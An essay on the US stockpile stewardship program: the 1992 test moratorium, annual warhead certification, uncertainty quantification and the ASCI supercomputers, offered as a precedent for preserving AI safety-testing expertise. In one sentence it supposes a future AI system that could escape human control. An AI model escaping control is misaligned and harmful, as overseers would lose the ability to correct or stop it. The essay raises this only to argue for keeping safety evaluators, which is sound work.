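# Stockpile Stewardship and the Post-Cold War Weapons Laboratories as Precedents for Preserving AI Safety Expertise

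## The weapons laboratories and the end of nuclear testing

Stockpile stewardship is the US program for keeping nuclear weapons safe and reliable without explosive tests, meaning tests that produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The United States carried out its last such test in September 1992, and Congress created the program the following year. Three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, do most of the scientific work. Before the program began, their staff learned much of their trade by designing weapons and exploding them under the Nevada desert. For more than thirty years the program has tried to preserve that knowledge without the activity that produced it. This makes it a possible precedent for preserving AI safety expertise, the ability to test AI models for dangerous behavior, explain it and prevent it.

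### The weapons and the places that made them

A thermonuclear weapon releases its energy in two stages. In the primary, chemical explosives compress a plutonium core, the pit, until a fission chain reaction begins, and a little tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, boosts the reaction. The energy of the primary then sets off the secondary, where fusion adds most of the power. These two stages contain few of the weapon's parts. According to the National Academies' 2002 *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, a typical modern weapon has about 6,000 components, and engineers can test everything outside the nuclear subsystem as often as they like, even under a test ban. When nuclear testing ended in 1992, they lost the chance to watch the two stages work together.

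Los Alamos, in New Mexico, was founded in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project. Livermore, in California, followed in 1952, and the two competed to design the nuclear parts of each new weapon. Sandia did the engineering that turned a nuclear device into a weapon the military could store, carry and fire. The government owns all three laboratories and hires contractors to run them.

The plants were a much larger operation. Hanford in Washington and Savannah River in South Carolina made plutonium, and Savannah River also made tritium. Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Paducah in Kentucky enriched uranium, Fernald in Ohio turned uranium into metal, and Oak Ridge also machined uranium parts. Rocky Flats in Colorado made pits, Pinellas in Florida and Kansas City supplied non-nuclear components, and Pantex in Texas assembled the finished weapons. At its peak this complex employed more than a quarter of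 a million people, according to a Department of Energy (2015) history of the stewardship program, and it built about 70,000 warheads of more than 70 types during the Cold War. The three laboratories, four production sites and the Nevada test site remain, with about 59,000 contractor employees, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of the Energy Department, has overseen them since 2000.

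### What the tests taught

NNSA's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) gives the official total as 1,054 tests between July 1945 and September 1992, including 28 joint tests with the United Kingdom. Of the total, 928 took place in Nevada. The pace peaked at 98 tests in 1962, ran at 15 to 20 a year through most of the 1980s and had fallen to eight by 1991, so the laboratories were already getting fewer new results before testing stopped.

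Before each test, a designer calculated what the device would do. A crew then exploded it and instruments measured the result, so a wrong calculation was soon exposed. The laboratories worked the lessons into the next design. George Miller, then a senior manager at Livermore, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2000) that careers rose and fell at the test site and that he had won promotion by running successful tests. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), a panel that Congress set up to advise on recruiting and keeping skilled staff, likewise said that testing contributed to the evaluation of expert judgment at the laboratories.

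It is less clear how much the tests revealed about weapons already in service. The National Academies committee argued that there had always been too few tests to give a statistical basis for confidence in any weapon type. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories exploded about one stockpile weapon a year. Nearly all of these were newly produced, so the results showed hardly anything about aging and mainly concerned manufacture. Tests of a complete system, from launch to detonation, were even rarer. The commission could find only one attempt with a ballistic missile, a Polaris that a submarine fired in the Pacific in May 1962. The committee was making a case that the country could live without testing, and some designers put far more weight on tests, but even they described a test as above all a check on what they believed they understood.

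The weapons complex also relied heavily on replacing warheads. The commission noted that when inspectors found a fault, the complex could specify a fix and move quickly, "sometimes massively", to replace the defective weapons. Designers had expected a warhead to last roughly 13 years, and as long as new types kept arriving, nobody had to know in detail how a much older one would behave.

### How testing stopped

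The United States had paused testing once before, when President Eisenhower announced a moratorium that took effect at the end of October 1958. It lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and American tests began again two weeks later. A 1963 treaty confined testing to underground sites, and a treaty the two governments signed in 1974 capped each explosion at 150 kilotons.

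Congress imposed the testing moratorium that has lasted. In July 1992 President George H.W. Bush had limited the number, purpose and yield of tests, but he intended to continue testing. That autumn Congress attached the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment to an energy and water spending bill. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban* summarizes the terms as a nine-month halt, then a period of just over three years in which the laboratories could carry out up to 15 tests for safety and reliability, and no tests at all after September 30, 1996, unless another country tested. Bush signed the bill on October 2, about a week after the last test. In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (1992) he called the testing provision "highly objectionable" and promised to work for new legislation. His statement shows that he accepted the moratorium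 under protest, although some official accounts, including NNSA's list of tests, describe it as his announcement.

Bill Clinton, who took office in January 1993, extended the moratorium that July and again in March 1994, and the laboratories never used any of the 15 tests the law allowed. In 1993 he also signed a directive that set the policy for maintaining the arsenal without tests and required the country to stay able to resume testing within 24 to 36 months. On August 11, 1995, in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995), he announced that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" treaty. This standard bans any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but allows subcritical experiments, in which researchers compress plutonium with explosives without starting one.

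Clinton attached safeguards to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions. One committed the United States to maintaining modern laboratories and research programs that would attract and keep weapons scientists. Another required it to keep the basic ability to resume testing, and a third committed the President to consider leaving the treaty if the government could no longer vouch for a critical weapon type. The United States was the first country to sign the treaty, on September 24, 1996.

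The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on October 13, 1999, with 48 votes for, 51 against and one senator voting present, far from the two-thirds a treaty needs. Much of the debate was about whether stockpile stewardship could work. Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, former senior national security officials, wrote to the Senate that nobody had yet made the scientific case that the country could maintain its weapons over the long term without testing. They supported the stewardship program but thought it was too immature to judge. Victor Reis, one of the program's chief architects, blamed the defeat on the failure to debate the treaty and its safeguards as a single package.

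The treaty has still not entered into force. The moratorium has continued since the vote, but it now rests on presidential policy, because under the 1992 law any foreign test since 1996 lifts the ban, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) reports that President Trump suggested in the autumn of 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that it remained unclear what, if anything, would change. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, an analysis from CISAC, a Stanford research center, reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said the government would not resume nuclear explosive tests. In July 2026 GAO still described the moratorium as in force. That September, NNSA used chemical explosives for an underground blast in Nevada meant to improve its detection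 of foreign tests (NNSA 2026).

### Three endings at once

Most public argument has been about testing, which the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise thought too narrow a focus. The development and production of new weapons ended at about the same time as testing, following a 1989 decision by the first Bush administration. This also stopped the steady replacement of old weapons, so the average age of the stockpile began to rise. The plans of the 1990s provided for new components in existing weapons but no new weapons.

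Each of these endings made the others harder to manage. Weapons contain plastic explosives, metals and radioactive materials that act on one another for decades, so an aging weapon raises questions that a new one does not. Weapons scientists compare it to a car left in the sun for years. A smaller complex cannot replace weapons wholesale when a finding raises doubts, so its experts have to anticipate failures and choose repairs carefully, using evidence that the commission called "less decisive" than a full nuclear detonation.

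The National Academies committee judged that the lack of new weapons programs was a bigger obstacle to recruiting and keeping good people than the lack of tests. Critics of the treaty, by contrast, said that the laboratories could not stay competent without tests. If the committee was right, the 1992 moratorium was only part of the cause of the staffing problem, and resuming tests alone would not have solved it.

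### Four kinds of loss

What the observers of the 1990s feared losing falls under four headings: written records, tacit knowledge, equipment and institutions.

The written records were the easiest to save. The laboratories held detailed data from more than 1,000 tests over four decades, including some on unexplained anomalies, and by 2000 archivists were updating the data and entering it into computer data banks. The old results were now also useful for checking simulations, since accounting for an odd result from a past test would be strong evidence that a simulation was sound.

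Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people learn by practicing alongside experienced colleagues and that nobody has fully written down. The laboratories depended on it more than their managers had realized. Designers had passed on what they knew through informal apprenticeships, and a Los Alamos archivist told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was surprising how many details existed "almost in the realm of folklore". The archivists began videotaping long interviews with older designers and engineers. These tapes could record what a designer remembered to mention, but they were less suited to conveying the instinct that a calculation looks wrong, and the people who had that instinct were nearing retirement. A fusion scientist at Los Alamos compared the situation after testing ended to an obstacle course in the dark, with the last flash of lightning in 1992, the year of the final US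 test.

Weapons designers also needed plants that could make the parts they specified, and that capacity shrank. In 1985 the weapons complex had 29.1 million square feet of floor space; by 2005, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, it was due to have 6.4 million. By 2000, Pantex was the only one of seven major plants working near its Cold War pace, and it was mainly dismantling weapons. The National Academies committee concluded that if the country had wanted more weapons of a proven design, limited pit production capacity would have been a bigger obstacle than the test ban. Support for test readiness has also declined. The goal of being able to resume testing within 24 to 36 months still stands, but NNSA has had no separate budget for it since fiscal year 2010 and relies on subcritical experiments and other current work to keep the necessary skills in use.

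Institutions are harder to inventory. Miller said that the end of the Cold War had swept away the whole organization for designing and testing weapons, along with its system of rewards. Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director, doubted that the staff could "keep from fooling ourselves about how good we are" without new experimental facilities. The old system had given people a reason to join, and it had provided an outside check on reputation, which even good archives could not provide. The commission met staff who doubted the government's commitment to their work, the survival of their sites and the security of their own jobs, and it warned that the weapons program was taking on the image of "a sunset industry". The laboratories and plants had already lost a good part of their workforce during the 1990s.

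There are now similar worries about AI safety expertise. Few people can test a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for dangerous behavior and judge whether a clean result can be trusted. Most of them work in a handful of companies and government institutes, and some of what they know is unpublished. A funding slump, a change of government policy or a halt to the training of new models could disperse them, perhaps shortly before the appearance of an AI system that could escape human control. Their knowledge could also become outdated even if they all kept their jobs, because AI models change within months, while the weapons laboratories have spent three decades maintaining much the same warhead designs.

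## Certifying warheads without exploding them

By the summer of 1993 the United States had a fixed set of warhead designs and no settled way of certifying them without tests. When President Clinton extended the moratorium that July, he promised only to "explore other means" of keeping confidence in the weapons. Congress was more specific about expertise, and its defense authorization act for fiscal year 1994 called for preserving the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016, *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*). The law that set up stockpile stewardship thus treated expertise as worth protecting in its own right, but left the Energy Department to work out how.

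### The founding bargain

The task fell to Victor Reis, who took charge of the department's weapons programs in August 1993. The three laboratories had traditionally opposed a test ban, since testing dominated their work. To win their support, Reis recalls in *The architect of stockpile stewardship* (Spivey, 2020), he asked each director to send one senior weapons designer and one senior scientist to an offsite meeting. There he told them that the country would probably build no more new weapons and do no more testing. Confidence in the old weapons would have to come from experiments and computer simulation.

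The group proposed giving each laboratory a major new research facility and a dedicated high-performance computer. In return, the laboratories took on the new job of learning enough about nuclear explosions to find and fix faults in aging weapons, advise the President on whether testing had to resume, and carry out the tests if it did. Reis thought the scientists could not resist such a hard problem, though he recalled that they were skeptical at first and agreed to try if the money came. The same facts also support a less flattering but compatible reading, that the government bought the laboratories' consent to a test ban.

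The planners put the cost at $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about what the testing program had cost. They expected the stockpile to fall from some 11,000 weapons to between 1,500 and 5,000 over two decades. This reduction would not lower the cost, because much of the money paid for scientists, facilities and computers that even a small stockpile would need. At a twentieth-anniversary conference, the former deputy energy secretary Charles Curtis gave the figure as $4.5 billion a year and called it "relatively modest", according to Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015).

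The military needed persuading too. Reis recalled that Defense Department officials compared the plan to flying an airplane nobody had tested. He suggested that General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ask the three laboratory directors face to face whether they could maintain the stockpile without tests. Shalikashvili did so, then said that somebody should ask them every year. That became the annual assessment of whether the weapons remain safe and reliable and whether a test is needed.

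The directors' assurances were part of the case for the zero-yield treaty that Clinton announced in August 1995, although Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz admitted at the 2015 conference that the directors "got a little bit wobbly" about them for a while. Clinton then set out the bargain in six safeguards, lettered A to F. They covered the stewardship program, modern laboratories, test readiness, better monitoring of foreign tests, better intelligence on foreign arsenals, and possible withdrawal from the treaty. Safeguard F also named the people whose advice would count if confidence in a weapon failed: the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the laboratory directors, the commander of the nuclear forces and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the annual assessment continued.

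### The yearly cycle

*FY 1999 Report* (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 1999) gives the fullest public account of how the assessment worked in its early years. It comes from a panel of five, chaired by former Livermore director John Foster, that Congress had created to judge the process.

The cycle starts with a random sample of warheads. Under the scheme the National Academies committee described in 2002, the weapons complex withdrew 22 of each type every two years, or 21 if the type numbered fewer than 500. The aim was a 90 percent chance of catching any flaw present in at least a tenth of the warheads. If one warhead in ten has a flaw, the chance that 22 random picks all miss it is 0.9 to the 22nd power, or about 10 percent. A flaw in one warhead in a hundred would escape a sample that size about 80 percent of the time.

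Technicians took apart and inspected the withdrawn warheads, and every year they cut up the nuclear components of one weapon of each type. They ran functional tests on the non-nuclear parts of about 70 percent of the sample. They rebuilt the remaining 30 percent with instruments in place of the nuclear parts and flight-tested them.

When an inspector found something odd, the laboratories opened a formal investigation. Designers compared the part with its original specifications and with records of past nuclear tests. They also simulated the weapon using computer codes they had adjusted to reproduce old test results. The Foster panel noted that these codes contained tens of thousands of equations and numbers, some based on sound experiments and others on rough guesses, so users needed years of experience to know which results to believe. Subcritical experiments and other laboratory work supplied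 new data.

Sandia and the laboratory responsible for a warhead type's nuclear parts, either Los Alamos or Livermore, then wrote a report on that type. The report covered safety, reliability, yield, open investigations and planned changes, and stated whether any problem called for a nuclear test. Staff from the other laboratories criticized the draft. Then, in parallel, each laboratory director wrote a letter to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, a team of outside experts advised the commander of the nuclear forces, and the Nuclear Weapons Council wrote its own report. The two secretaries sent a joint memorandum to the President, who by custom wrote to Congress. Reis and his coauthors reported in 2016 that the secretaries had certified the stockpile after every assessment over two decades.

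The Foster panel pointed out that all three reviews relied on the same detailed work by the laboratories. Nobody above the military project groups for each weapon examined that work closely, and some of those groups lacked experience. The strongest check came from Los Alamos and Livermore reviewing each other's work. The panel regarded these peer reviews as a substitute for the challenge to assumptions and the risk of failure that testing used to provide. Livermore's director, William Goldstein, said in 2015 that this mutual review had been critical to the program's success.

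However, one early check, called dual revalidation, took about three and a half years and drew heavily on the most experienced designers. In it, the laboratories reexamined the design and test data of the W76, a submarine missile warhead. Agnew and colleagues calculated that checking the whole stockpile at that pace would take more than 30 years. They wanted a faster version, but by early 2001 the department had no plans for another dual revalidation. Sandia had no sister laboratory to check its work. Anyone copying this arrangement in another field would need to fund two groups that can each do the whole job, and have some of their best people spend time on checking.

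The panel also feared that incentives could turn the process into what it called a "looking-good" exercise, in which nobody asks hard questions. Secrecy, for example, made bad news slightly harder to report. Officials had classified the assessments, all favorable so far, at a level that fitted a favorable answer, and an unfavorable one would have needed a higher classification. The panel recommended that each laboratory regularly set up a "devil's advocate" team of insiders and outsiders. The team would assume that a warhead could fail and write down every way it might happen over the next ten years, without judging whether it would.

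The way the laboratories reported reliability was a deeper problem. They had always counted the nuclear components as 100 percent reliable in their formal figures, provided the parts around them worked, so a warhead's published reliability was that of its non-nuclear parts. A reader who did not know this would take the figure as proof that the nuclear components worked, though they were the only part of the weapon nobody could test.

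### Margin and uncertainty

In 2001 Los Alamos and Livermore began work on a common way to express confidence in the nuclear parts as numbers, called quantification of margins and uncertainties. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) explains it by analogy with a gasoline engine, in which the valves must open, the spark plugs must fire and the fuel must ignite. Weapons experts draw up a similar watch list of what must go right. For each item they estimate the margin, which is how far the expected performance exceeds the minimum needed, and the uncertainty, which is how wrong that estimate could be. They divide the margin by the uncertainty to get a confidence ratio.

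Suppose designers estimate that a secondary needs 100 units of energy from its primary, and predict that the primary will deliver 130. The margin is 30 units. The prediction could be 12 units too high, and the estimated requirement could be 8 units too low.

The cautious method is to add the two errors, which gives an uncertainty of 20 and a ratio of 1.5. This assumes that both errors go the wrong way at full size. The primary would then deliver only 118 against a need of 108, and the weapon would still work. If the errors are independent, however, both are unlikely to do so. Statisticians would instead take the square root of the sum of the squared errors, √(144 + 64), or about 14.4, which gives a ratio of about 2.1.

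Now suppose that aging cuts the predicted output to 118.

| | Before aging | After aging |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted output | 130 | 118 |
| Margin above 100 | 30 | 18 |
| Ratio with errors added (20) | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Ratio with errors combined as independent (14.4) | 2.1 | 1.25 |

The weapon passes if the errors are treated as independent but fails if they are added, because in the worst case it would then deliver 106 when it needs 108. The same weapon with the same data can therefore pass or fail, depending on whether experts believe the errors are independent.

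That is hard to establish. The 2002 National Academies committee observed that in many cases designers' only estimate of the minimum output a secondary needs comes from calculations of doubtful validity. If one code produces both the prediction and the requirement, a single flaw could make the prediction too high and the requirement too low. It could also shift both numbers in the same direction, so that the errors partly cancel.

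GAO found that the two laboratories were pursuing different approaches to calculating and combining uncertainties. The heads of their weapons programs had written in 2003 that the margin must "significantly" exceed the uncertainty, but they did not define the word. A second National Academies committee, in *Use of the QMU Methodology* (2009), found no agreement on whether a stated uncertainty meant one standard deviation or two. If the 12 and the 8 in the example are each one standard deviation and a reviewer insists on two, the combined uncertainty rises from 20 to 40, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is only 0.75 even before the weapon ages.

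The committee also used an example to show that a single ratio does not distinguish independent failures from shared ones. In one imaginary stockpile, sloppy manufacture means that 10 percent of the weapons will fail. In another, all the weapons are nearly identical, but the designers are unsure about a property of the material, so there is a 10 percent chance that every weapon will fail. In either stockpile, a single weapon has a 90 percent chance of working. Firing a second weapon raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent in the first stockpile but adds nothing in the second. Most of the laboratories' uncertainty about the physics is of the second, shared kind.

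The 2009 committee still judged the method sound and valuable. It thought the ratio was most useful when tracked over time, since engineers can use a falling ratio to decide when to replace a part even if they disagree about the pass mark. They can also sometimes avoid that disagreement by raising the margin. The 2002 committee had strongly urged measures of this kind, such as replacing a weapon's boost gas more often, which past tests had validated. In the invented example, bringing the predicted output back to 130 would restore a passing ratio under either way of combining the errors.

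The method matured slowly. NNSA stated that developing and applying it was 10 percent complete at the end of fiscal year 2004, but its officials could not show GAO how they had measured that. NNSA objected that the laboratories had already applied the method effectively and that GAO gave them too little credit. Several years later, a senior manager at Sandia told the National Academies committee that putting numbers on uncertainty was "a goal at this point, not a reality". The committee also concluded that any estimate of a simulation's accuracy for an experiment that has never been done must rely heavily on expert judgment. Experts can argue over the calculations in specific terms, which is an improvement on a designer's bare assurance, but the laboratories still need people who know when a code is likely to be wrong.

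### The dispute over whether this is enough

Distrust of such judgments had helped defeat the treaty in the Senate in 1999. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, helped lead the opposition. John Kerry, then also a senator, recalled in 2015 that skeptics had testified there was "no way possible except through explosive tests" to be sure of the stockpile.

The Foster panel, which reported less than a month after the vote, took a more moderate line. It saw no reason to question the assessments so far and thought that nobody would know for at least a decade how well stewardship worked. It worried mainly that the basis for confidence would slowly erode. Confidence still rested on tests of fairly new weapons, which would become less relevant as the weapons aged. Because each year's change would be slight, experts might not notice how much the weapons had come to differ from anything they had tested,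 and so become overconfident. The panel disclosed that since 1992 the laboratories had already changed some weapons in ways they would have checked with a nuclear test if allowed. The experts had reviewed the changes and accepted the risk.

Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2001) later went further in *FY 2000 Report to Congress*, calling some stockpile designs "fussy". Designers had cut so much weight and material that the margins were very thin, and past tests had shown inconsistencies that nobody understood. The panel wanted the laboratories to design sturdier replacements while people with test experience were still there to teach.

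The 2002 National Academies committee reached nearly opposite conclusions about much the same stockpile. It found the weapons robust, with none operating near the point of catastrophic failure. Its members expected inspection to catch the effects of aging and believed engineers could fix them by replacing parts. They thought new tests would not help much, since past ones had revealed so little about aging. They did not think the laboratories could certify new nuclear designs to the same standard as the old ones without tests, so they had less faith than the panel in untested replacements.

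The question of which description is right cannot be settled from the public record, because the evidence on margins is classified. In practice, the two groups disagreed less than their language suggests. Both wanted better inspection, and both thought the capacity to make new parts was a bigger weakness than most people realized. They disagreed about how long the old designs would remain safe to rely on. Congress took up the replacement idea in 2005 and had the laboratories compete to produce concepts, but it did not authorize development of either concept.

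Other critics thought that the program did too much science, and that the country needed only to keep inspecting its warheads and rebuild worn parts to the original specifications. The 2002 committee came close to this position. It named remanufacture as the preferred remedy for aging and warned against letting the largest research projects crowd out the work on which confidence most directly depended. According to GAO, NNSA spent about $7.6 billion, in 2005 dollars, on its six scientific campaigns from fiscal year 2001 through 2005. Supercomputing and fusion research took 83 percent of it, and the two campaigns that directly studied the primary and the secondary took about 7 percent.

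The best reply is that exact copies cannot be made. Workers had essentially made each weapon by hand, and the plants had since dismantled some of the production lines. Suppliers stop selling some adhesives, and regulators restrict some materials. Somebody therefore has to decide which small changes are harmless, and the committee thought this would take as much informed judgment as ever. It also accepted that the big facilities could help the laboratories attract good people in the meantime. So even a much simpler program would have needed expert weapons scientists, though it was unclear whether keeping them required billions of dollars' worth of new machines.

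Officials who had run the program or helped invent it later declared that it had worked. Frank Klotz, then head of NNSA, said at the 2015 conference that the laboratories now knew more about how the weapons work and age than explosive testing could have taught them. Reis told Spivey in 2020 that many in the weapons community thought the stockpile more robust than when testing stopped. They can point to years of inspections, repairs and better physics. But no nuclear explosion since 1992 has confirmed or contradicted a laboratory's judgment about a complete weapon, so the program's success has been measured by the continued confidence of the officials responsible for it.

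### Test readiness and the calls to resume

The ability to resume testing was meant to keep judgments of that confidence honest, since a director who reported a serious problem needed to know that the President could act on it. In 2001 the Energy Department still aimed to be able to test within 24 to 36 months, though it said that a simple test might take only 12. Agnew and colleagues saw no imminent need to test but called such delays unacceptable. They argued that a President who has to order a test a year or more in advance cannot foresee the political reaction at home or abroad, or the result, and will be tempted not to order it. They asked NNSA to study how to cut the delay to three or four months. Federal law (in the chapter *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters*) still requires NNSA to cover test readiness in its stockpile plan.

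President Trump's October 2025 call for new tests was hard to interpret, partly because he addressed it to the Department of War, his administration's name for the Pentagon. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, on their arms control podcast, that the Pentagon does not test warheads. The Energy Department regularly tests them, using methods that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests, while others thought it concerned missiles and other delivery systems. Later statements by the Vice President and the Secretary of Defense did not clear this up, and Energy Secretary Wright's assurance that there would be no nuclear explosions was still the clearest answer.

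Experts who spoke to Losey for *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other nations would follow and have a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out more nuclear tests than any other country, so its rivals would probably learn more from a new round than American designers would. Reis made a similar point in 2020, when he asked whether the country's strategic position would improve if Russia and China tested as well.

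The argument for resuming nuclear testing now rests less on the condition of American warheads than on what other countries may be doing. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the chemical explosion that NNSA set off in Nevada in September 2026 to allegations that China is secretly carrying out small "decoupled" tests, in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock. Within a week of the blast, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* that the administration was pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites.

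None of this has ended the moratorium so far. GAO attributes that to a continuing judgment that the country can keep its weapons safe and effective without explosive tests. But the work has grown beyond what was agreed in 1993. NNSA is running five warhead modernization programs, each estimated to cost between about $100 million and $28 billion, while rebuilding its factories. Its officials describe an effort of several hundred billion dollars and the agency's busiest period in three decades. These sums pay for much more than stewardship in the original sense, so they are not directly comparable to the $4.5 billion a year that Curtis remembered. GAO also found a gap in planning for the workforce, which Congress had stressed at the start. NNSA's 20-year science plan set priorities for 46 investments in facilities, but the agency had only initial estimates of the staff it would need and no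 plans to complete those estimates. After GAO recommended a full analysis, NNSA outlined steps to carry one out.

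## The supercomputing program

The annual assessment relies on computer codes that simulate a nuclear explosion. When nuclear testing stopped, those codes were too crude to replace it. In the mid-1990s the Energy Department set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to write better codes and obtain computers that could run them. Congress first funded the program for fiscal year 1996, and it spent more than $5.2 billion in its first decade, according to *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere 2009). Larzelere helped lead the program when it began and wrote its history under contract to Livermore, so his account is well informed but sympathetic.

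The program's planners set a deadline of 2005 because they expected most of the scientists who had taken part in nuclear tests to retire within about ten years. New codes had to be compared with the old test data before anyone could trust them, and the planners thought only these scientists could do this properly. Gil Weigand, the program's first director, said in Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998) that they were the only ones who could validate the new tools and get colleagues to accept them.

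### Three dimensions and less guesswork

A simulation divides an object into small cells, calculates quantities such as pressure and temperature in each one, then repeats the calculation after a tiny step of time. Before ASCI, the laboratories reduced the computation by assuming symmetry. If a sphere behaves the same way in every direction, a code needs to follow only one line from the center to the surface. That worked tolerably well for new weapons, but a crack or a patch of corrosion sits on one side of a part, so simulating an aging weapon takes all three dimensions. Halving the width of every cell in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells and usually requires halving the time step too, so the computation grows about sixteenfold.

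The older codes also relied on the rough guesses that the Foster panel noted. Randy Christensen, one of ASCI's leaders at Livermore, recalled that when a simulation disagreed with a test, designers adjusted "knobs" until the two matched. A knob was a number that stood in for physics nobody could yet calculate. Because no new test could expose a bad setting, the program aimed to replace the knobs with calculated physics, which required more computation for every cell.

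In 1994 Christensen and his colleague Charlie McMillan estimated how much computing power this would take. They started from the time the Cray Y-MP, a leading supercomputer of the day, needed to run a two-dimensional simulation of boosting in the primary.

| Step in the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Two-dimensional simulation | 500 Cray hours |
| Third dimension (1,000 times the work) | 500,000 Cray hours |
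| Calculated physics in place of knobs (100 times the work) | 50 million Cray hours |
| Finishing in 100 hours, about four days | 500,000 Crays at once |
| Each Cray doing 333 million operations a second | About 167 teraflops |

A teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations a second. The 100-hour limit was practical, since analysts needed results while the problem was still fresh in their minds. Los Alamos and Sandia independently confirmed the estimate, and the program set its target at 100 teraflops after allowing for more efficient programming. The target was an order-of-magnitude estimate, because both large multipliers were round numbers and Christensen and McMillan warned that the total would change as the codes developed. They also expected that at about this speed scientists could begin to tell flaws in the physics from errors caused by coarse cells.

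Livermore's best machine at the time ran at 13.7 billion operations a second, so the lab would need a successor more than 7,000 times as fast. Reis and colleagues put the planners' goal at a 10,000-fold speedup over the fastest machines within ten years. That meant doubling speed every nine months, while the computer industry expected each doubling to take 18. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1996 that the three-dimensional calculations would take 100 years on existing machines. Bruce Tarter, the director of Livermore, later admitted that he had been "very skeptical" of the idea.

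### Checking the codes

Faster machines would not fix errors in the codes, so the program distinguished two kinds of checks. Verification means checking that a code solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that the equations are the right ones by comparing the code's results with the real world.

Larzelere illustrates simulation with a cannonball dropped from a tower, and the same example shows the difference between verification and validation. A simple code might calculate the distance fallen as half of 9.8 times the square of the time in seconds, which gives 19.6 meters after two seconds. If the code gives 39.2, the programmer has left out the half, and verification, here a check by hand, will find the mistake. Even a verified code would be badly wrong about a feather, because the equation ignores air resistance. The programmer would discover this through validation,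 here by dropping a feather.

To verify a weapons code, programmers can run it on problems with known exact answers, or check that its errors shrink at the expected rate as the cells in its grid get smaller. Validation mainly compares the code's results with archived nuclear tests, subcritical experiments and other laboratory work. A code that designers have tuned to a particular test will reproduce that test whether or not its physics is right, so only a test they did not use for tuning is a fair check. Because the archive of tests no longer grows, new experiments are valuable even though none reproduces a complete explosion.

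The program's managers had underestimated the work of verification and validation, and gave it its own budget only in 1997, after discussions with weapons scientists. Until the early 1990s a few people, often with one main author, wrote each weapons code, so much of the understanding of it left when they did. ASCI instead used teams of 20 to 30 people who worked together for several years and reran a standard set of problems every night to catch new errors. Mike McCoy, who ran the program at Livermore, said that computers come and go while "the codes and code teams endure". Two researchers who reviewed code projects at Los Alamos and Livermore, including some that failed, concluded that highly competent staff mattered most.

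Larzelere reports that the laboratories produced the first three-dimensional simulations of an exploding primary in fiscal year 2000, of a secondary in 2001 and of a complete weapon in 2002. A Livermore manager described these milestones as proofs of principle. Later milestones focused on making the physics more accurate.

### Buying machines that did not exist

In 1994 no company sold a computer large enough for the program, and the companies that might have built one were in trouble. They had designed their machines for the government, their best customer, and few commercial buyers wanted them, so their market shrank when defense spending fell after the Cold War. Nine manufacturers presented papers at the program's first workshop that September, and within a year four of them had gone bankrupt or left the business.

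Weigand and Reis wanted machines built from commercial parts. The market for personal computers had made microprocessors cheap, and thousands of them working in parallel might outperform any specially designed processor. Many experts thought that such machines would be almost impossible to program and would break down constantly. In January 1995, before ASCI had any funding of its own, Weigand announced that Sandia would get the first machine. This stunned the computing directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, who had each expected their own lab to be first.

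Intel built the machine, ASCI Red, from 9,216 of the processors it was selling for desktop computers. In December 1996 ASCI Red became the first computer to reach one teraflop, about three years earlier than many computer scientists had thought possible. Intel left the supercomputer business within a year because it was competing with the companies that bought its processors.

For the next purchase, ASCI Blue, the laboratories gave more weight to what manufacturers could sell to other customers. They set a few firm requirements and a longer list of targets, and let each company decide which targets it could meet at a reasonable price. The winner would deliver a small early system for programmers to work on and the full machine two years later, with laboratory staff helping to develop it. The budget covered one machine, but Reis and Weigand bought two because a second design reduced the risk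 of failure and networks were not yet secure enough for weapons scientists at one laboratory to use a computer at another. Both companies had to change their designs during the project, and the laboratories accepted the changes.

| Machine | Laboratory | Date | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | June 1997 | 1.3 teraflops |
| Blue Mountain | Los Alamos | November 1999 | 1.6 teraflops |
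| Blue Pacific | Livermore | November 1999 | 2.1 teraflops |
| Purple | Livermore | 2005 | 100 teraflops (peak) |
| BlueGene/L | Livermore | 2005 | 360 teraflops (peak) |
| Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 2008 | 1 petaflop (1,000 teraflops) |
| Sequoia | Livermore | 2012 | 17 petaflops |
| El Capitan | Livermore | November 2026 | 1.8 exaflops (1.8 million teraflops) |

Purple met the ten-year target on time. ASCI spent only about 15 percent of its money in that decade on computers and more than 80 percent on researchers. The program, renamed Advanced Simulation and Computing in 2002, has continued to buy machines in the same way.

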